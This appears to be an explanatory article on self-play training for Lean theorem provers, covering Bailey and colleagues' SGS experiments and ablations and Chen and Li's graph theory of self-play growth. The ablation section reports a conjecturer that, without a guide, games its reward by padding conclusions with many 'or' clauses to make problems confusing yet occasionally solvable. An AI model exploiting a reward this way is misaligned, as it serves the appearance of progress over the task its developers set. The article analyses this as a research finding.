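Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. The total cannot fall below 0, and any problem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores 0.

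Suppose the prover solves a problem in two of eight attempts. R_solve is then 0.75, provided the problem is outside the batch's top 30%. If the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, its score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. The table compares this with other cases, assuming all of them are also outside the top 30%.

| Successful attempts | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score | Reward |
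|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 of 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 of 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 of 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

SGS then rescales the rewards so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If those were 0 and 7, the reward of 4.5 would become 0.64. Under the batch condition, whether a problem counts as too easy depends on the other problems in the batch. The same problem would earn nothing in a batch where the prover solved more than 70% of the problems less often than two times in eight.

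The prover's update is simpler. It raises the probability of each correct proof of a problem that the prover solved in at most half of its attempts. With eight attempts, these are the problems it solved one to four times. Failed proofs and correct proofs of easier problems have no direct effect.

### The experiment

Bailey and colleagues wanted to see how many problems from a small, fixed set a prover could eventually solve. They started with a large collection of problems translated into Lean, removed those that existing provers solved easily or could disprove, and took a random sample of 5,000. They then removed the statements that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged unprovable, which left 3,323 problems.

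The starting model was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on Lean. It was poor at following other instructions. When used as the guide, it formatted its ratings correctly only 54.7% of the time before the group fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written with GPT-4.1 mini.

Bailey and colleagues first compared three ways of training the prover without a conjecturer and used the best one, the update described above, as their reinforcement-learning baseline. SGS stayed ahead of this baseline throughout. It passed the baseline's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated limit is 7% higher than the baseline's. SGS overtook STP after about a million generated proofs.

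The baseline failed to solve 1,346 of the problems in 4 million generations, and SGS solved almost 10% of these in 8 million. SGS had twice the budget, and these were the problems that one baseline run had failed on, so a second baseline run might also have solved a few. Still, the baseline had nearly levelled off, while SGS made steady progress on these problems from the start.

After 6.3 million generations, SGS had solved more of the 3,323 problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times as large, solved with four attempts at each. This doesn't show that the small model is a better prover in general, because over 200 rounds SGS makes 1,600 attempts at each problem it has not yet solved, trains on the results, and counts every problem it solves even once. The experiment had no separate test set, so it didn't measure how much of the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar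 problems.

### Which parts of SGS mattered

The group then removed or changed parts of the method:

| Version | What happened during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Generated problems stayed about as simple as the targets | Estimated limit of 67.1% |
| No guide | Conclusions became long and convoluted | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer not trained | The prover outgrew the generated problems | Fewer than without the guide, more than the baseline |
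| No guide, and no target shown to the conjecturer | Many solvable problems, but none that helped with the targets | No better than the baseline |
| Full SGS with a different update for the prover | The prover's attempts became nearly identical | No better than that update without a conjecturer |

Without the guide, more than 80% of the generated problems eventually had conclusions made of parts joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The statement "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so a conjecturer can presumably add parts to make a problem confusing without making it unprovable. These problems earned a good reward because the prover solved them occasionally. The prover had more solvable problems to train on than in full SGS, yet it solved fewer targets.

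Minimo's long statements about the identity element were a milder case of the same problem. The guide prevented it here, but with considerable human help. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the problems generated during a long trial run, then wrote scoring rules telling the guide to mark down problems with those flaws, including a specific penalty for conclusions with many alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can enforce such a rule over a long run. It is weaker evidence for the group's main hypothesis, that a model can judge whether one problem will help to solve another, because no version used the relevance score without the complexity score.

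The guide affected the quality of the problems more than the number of targets solved. The estimated limits with and without the guide differ by only 1.6 percentage points, although full SGS was ahead at every stage of training. Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target mattered more. Two versions had neither a guide nor any other protection against bad problems, and only the one that saw the targets clearly beat the baseline.

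When the conjecturer was not trained, it kept writing the same range of problems while the prover improved. Fewer of these problems were therefore useful for training, and the loop gradually turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write the problem variants it trained on, so that training might reach the same limit if it ran long enough.

The last version in the table failed because of *entropy collapse*, a loss of variety in the prover's outputs. Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, which compares attempts at the same problem much as GRPO does. The prover soon became nearly deterministic. A prover that writes almost the same proof eight times will usually succeed every time or fail every time. Both outcomes give the conjecturer a reward of 0, which left it almost nothing to learn from. In plCoP, overconfident policies harmed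 only the prover's own search, but here the lack of variety also stopped the conjecturer from improving. The group suggests that CISPO might still work with a reward for entropy or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Some evidence suggests that the generated problems helped with their particular targets. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the prover trained on a target's related problems more and more often as it came closer to solving the target. This would happen if the related problems were stepping stones, but also if the prover were getting better at that kind of mathematics for other reasons.

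### How far to trust an estimated limit

Nobody has run these systems long enough to see where they stop, so Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the number of generations, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the limit the curve approaches but never reaches. At C = C_mid, the system has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how quickly the rest follows. Further progress takes many more generations long before the curve nears the limit. For example, with R₀ = 40%, A = 67% and B = 1, the curve is at 53.5% when C = C_mid, at 61.6% with four times as many generations, and at 64.3% with nine times as many.

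The group left out the first 100,000 generations because the rapid gains there distorted the fit. To test how much the estimated limit depended on the remaining data, they removed the last 30% of the SGS run, which lowered the estimate by 1.6%. They also ran 100 fits, each on a random half of the data. The estimates had a standard deviation of 1.1%, so the group advises caution about smaller differences.

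Removing the end of the run is the more informative test, because it checks whether the earlier part predicts what came later. Keeping a random half of the points is a weaker test, because they still cover the whole run and neighbouring points on a cumulative curve are nearly the same. Both tests reuse a single training run, so they don't show how much the limit would vary between runs. The 1.6-point difference between the versions with and without a guide could be within that variation.

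The formula also assumes that there is a limit, so a good fit cannot show whether learning would stop. And it assumes that the system will keep behaving as it has so far. The version without a guide began producing far more convoluted problems after about 4 million generations, and a curve fitted to its first few million could not have predicted that change. Bailey and colleagues treat the estimates as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement.

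If the estimate for SGS is roughly right, about a third of the problems would remain unsolved however long it ran. Some of these may be false statements that the filters missed. Bailey and colleagues also expect that a fixed guide will not be good enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice problem that helps will change as the prover improves. They suggest training the guide to favour practice problems whose targets were solved soon afterwards, but have not tried this.

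### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li use a graph of theorems to give conditions under which self-play would not stall. They connect two theorems if the success rates of any prover of a given type on the two would differ by at most p/2, where p is the success rate that training achieves. If p is 0.5, a prover that succeeds on one theorem half of the time will succeed on each neighbouring theorem at least a quarter of the time, so a few attempts are usually enough to find a proof to train on.

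The theory also assumes that a starting collection of theorems has known proofs, that training on a collection gives a prover that reaches the success rate p on all but a small share ε of it, and that the conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem. In each round, the conjecturer moves from the current theorems to random neighbours, the prover finds proofs of these, and a new prover trains on them.

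Whether this leads to exponential growth depends on how well connected the graph is. For any finite set of theorems A, let deg(A) be the total number of connections its members have, counting those inside the set twice, and let |∂A| be the number that lead out of it. Chen and Li require a constant κ such that

deg(A) ≤ κ · |∂A|

for every finite set A. However many theorems the prover has mastered, a fixed share of their connections must lead to theorems outside the set.

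An endless branching tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets this condition. Any n theorems in it have 3n connections in total, and at least n + 2 of these lead outside the group, so κ = 3 is enough. An endless line of theorems does not meet it, because a stretch of n theorems has 2n connections but only two lead outside, so the share leading outside shrinks towards zero as n grows.

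If the condition holds and ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the guaranteed number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds is proportional to

( (1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)) )²ᵗ

In the tree with κ = 3, training can fail on at most about 5.6% of the theorems. With κ = 10, the limit is 0.5%. With κ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the number of theorems the prover is guaranteed to be able to prove grows by about 10% per round, or tenfold in 25 rounds. The proof works because random moves through such a graph spread the training theorems more and more widely, so a prover that can prove nearly all of them must be able to prove many theorems.

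### Measuring diversity

Because this growth can consist of many versions of the same idea, Chen and Li also count the theorems within τ steps of something the prover can prove, since the prover might reach these with a little extra reasoning. To make this number large, they propose training on collections with a high diversity, defined as

Div(μ) = 1 / Σₓ ( q(x)² / π(x) )

Here μ is the distribution of training theorems, q(x) is the chance that a walk of τ random steps from a random training theorem ends at theorem x, and π(x) is the chance that a very long random walk ends there. Suppose there are 1,000 theorems, all with the same number of neighbours. The diversity is 0.05 if the short walks end evenly spread over 50 of them, and 0.10 if they end evenly spread over 100. The maximum is 1.

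Chen and Li's improved conjecturer gives more weight to neighbours from which random walks lead to different places. This helps when the graph consists of dense clusters with few connections between them. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 closely related theorems, and each theorem has one connection to each of five other clusters. A conjecturer that picks neighbours at random would leave the cluster about 0.5% of the time. The improved one would leave about 83% of the time, because the neighbours inside the cluster all lead to the same places and count as near-duplicates. Chen and Li prove this only for a very regular kind of clustered graph.

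### How realistic the assumptions are

The definition of a connection is demanding because a connection has to hold for every prover of the given type. Language models can memorise, so the type may well include a prover that has memorised the proof of one theorem and cannot prove a slight variant. Such a prover would rule out a connection between the two. If the type of prover is flexible enough, few connections might remain, and the condition for exponential growth would fail.

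Chen and Li acknowledge that the similarity of success rates is plausible only for some provers. Their example uses a group in which every element is a power gᶻ of one element g. Each theorem states that a particular element has such an exponent z, and the proof is that exponent. Multiplying the element by g raises the exponent by 1, so a prover that can solve one case can easily solve the next. But these theorems form a circle, and even a long stretch of it connects to the rest only at its two ends, as on the endless line. The example shows that such connections can exist, but the guarantee of exponential growth does not apply to it.

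In practice, conjecturers also cannot reliably list the theorems closely related to a given theorem. In STP's Isabelle run, the prover may have failed to prove as many as half of the conjectures, even though the conjecturer had been trained to propose statements the prover could prove.

A system can also prove more and more theorems without making progress on a chosen set of problems. In SGS, the conjecturer that never saw the targets supplied plenty of solvable problems, but the prover solved no more targets than the baseline. The theory has no targets, and its conjecturer does not adapt to what is difficult for the current prover. STP and SGS both depend on that adaptation. Chen and Li also point out that their conjecturer always starts from a single theorem. It cannot combine a proof that X implies Y with a proof that Y implies Z to propose that X implies Z, which is how many useful lemmas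 arise.
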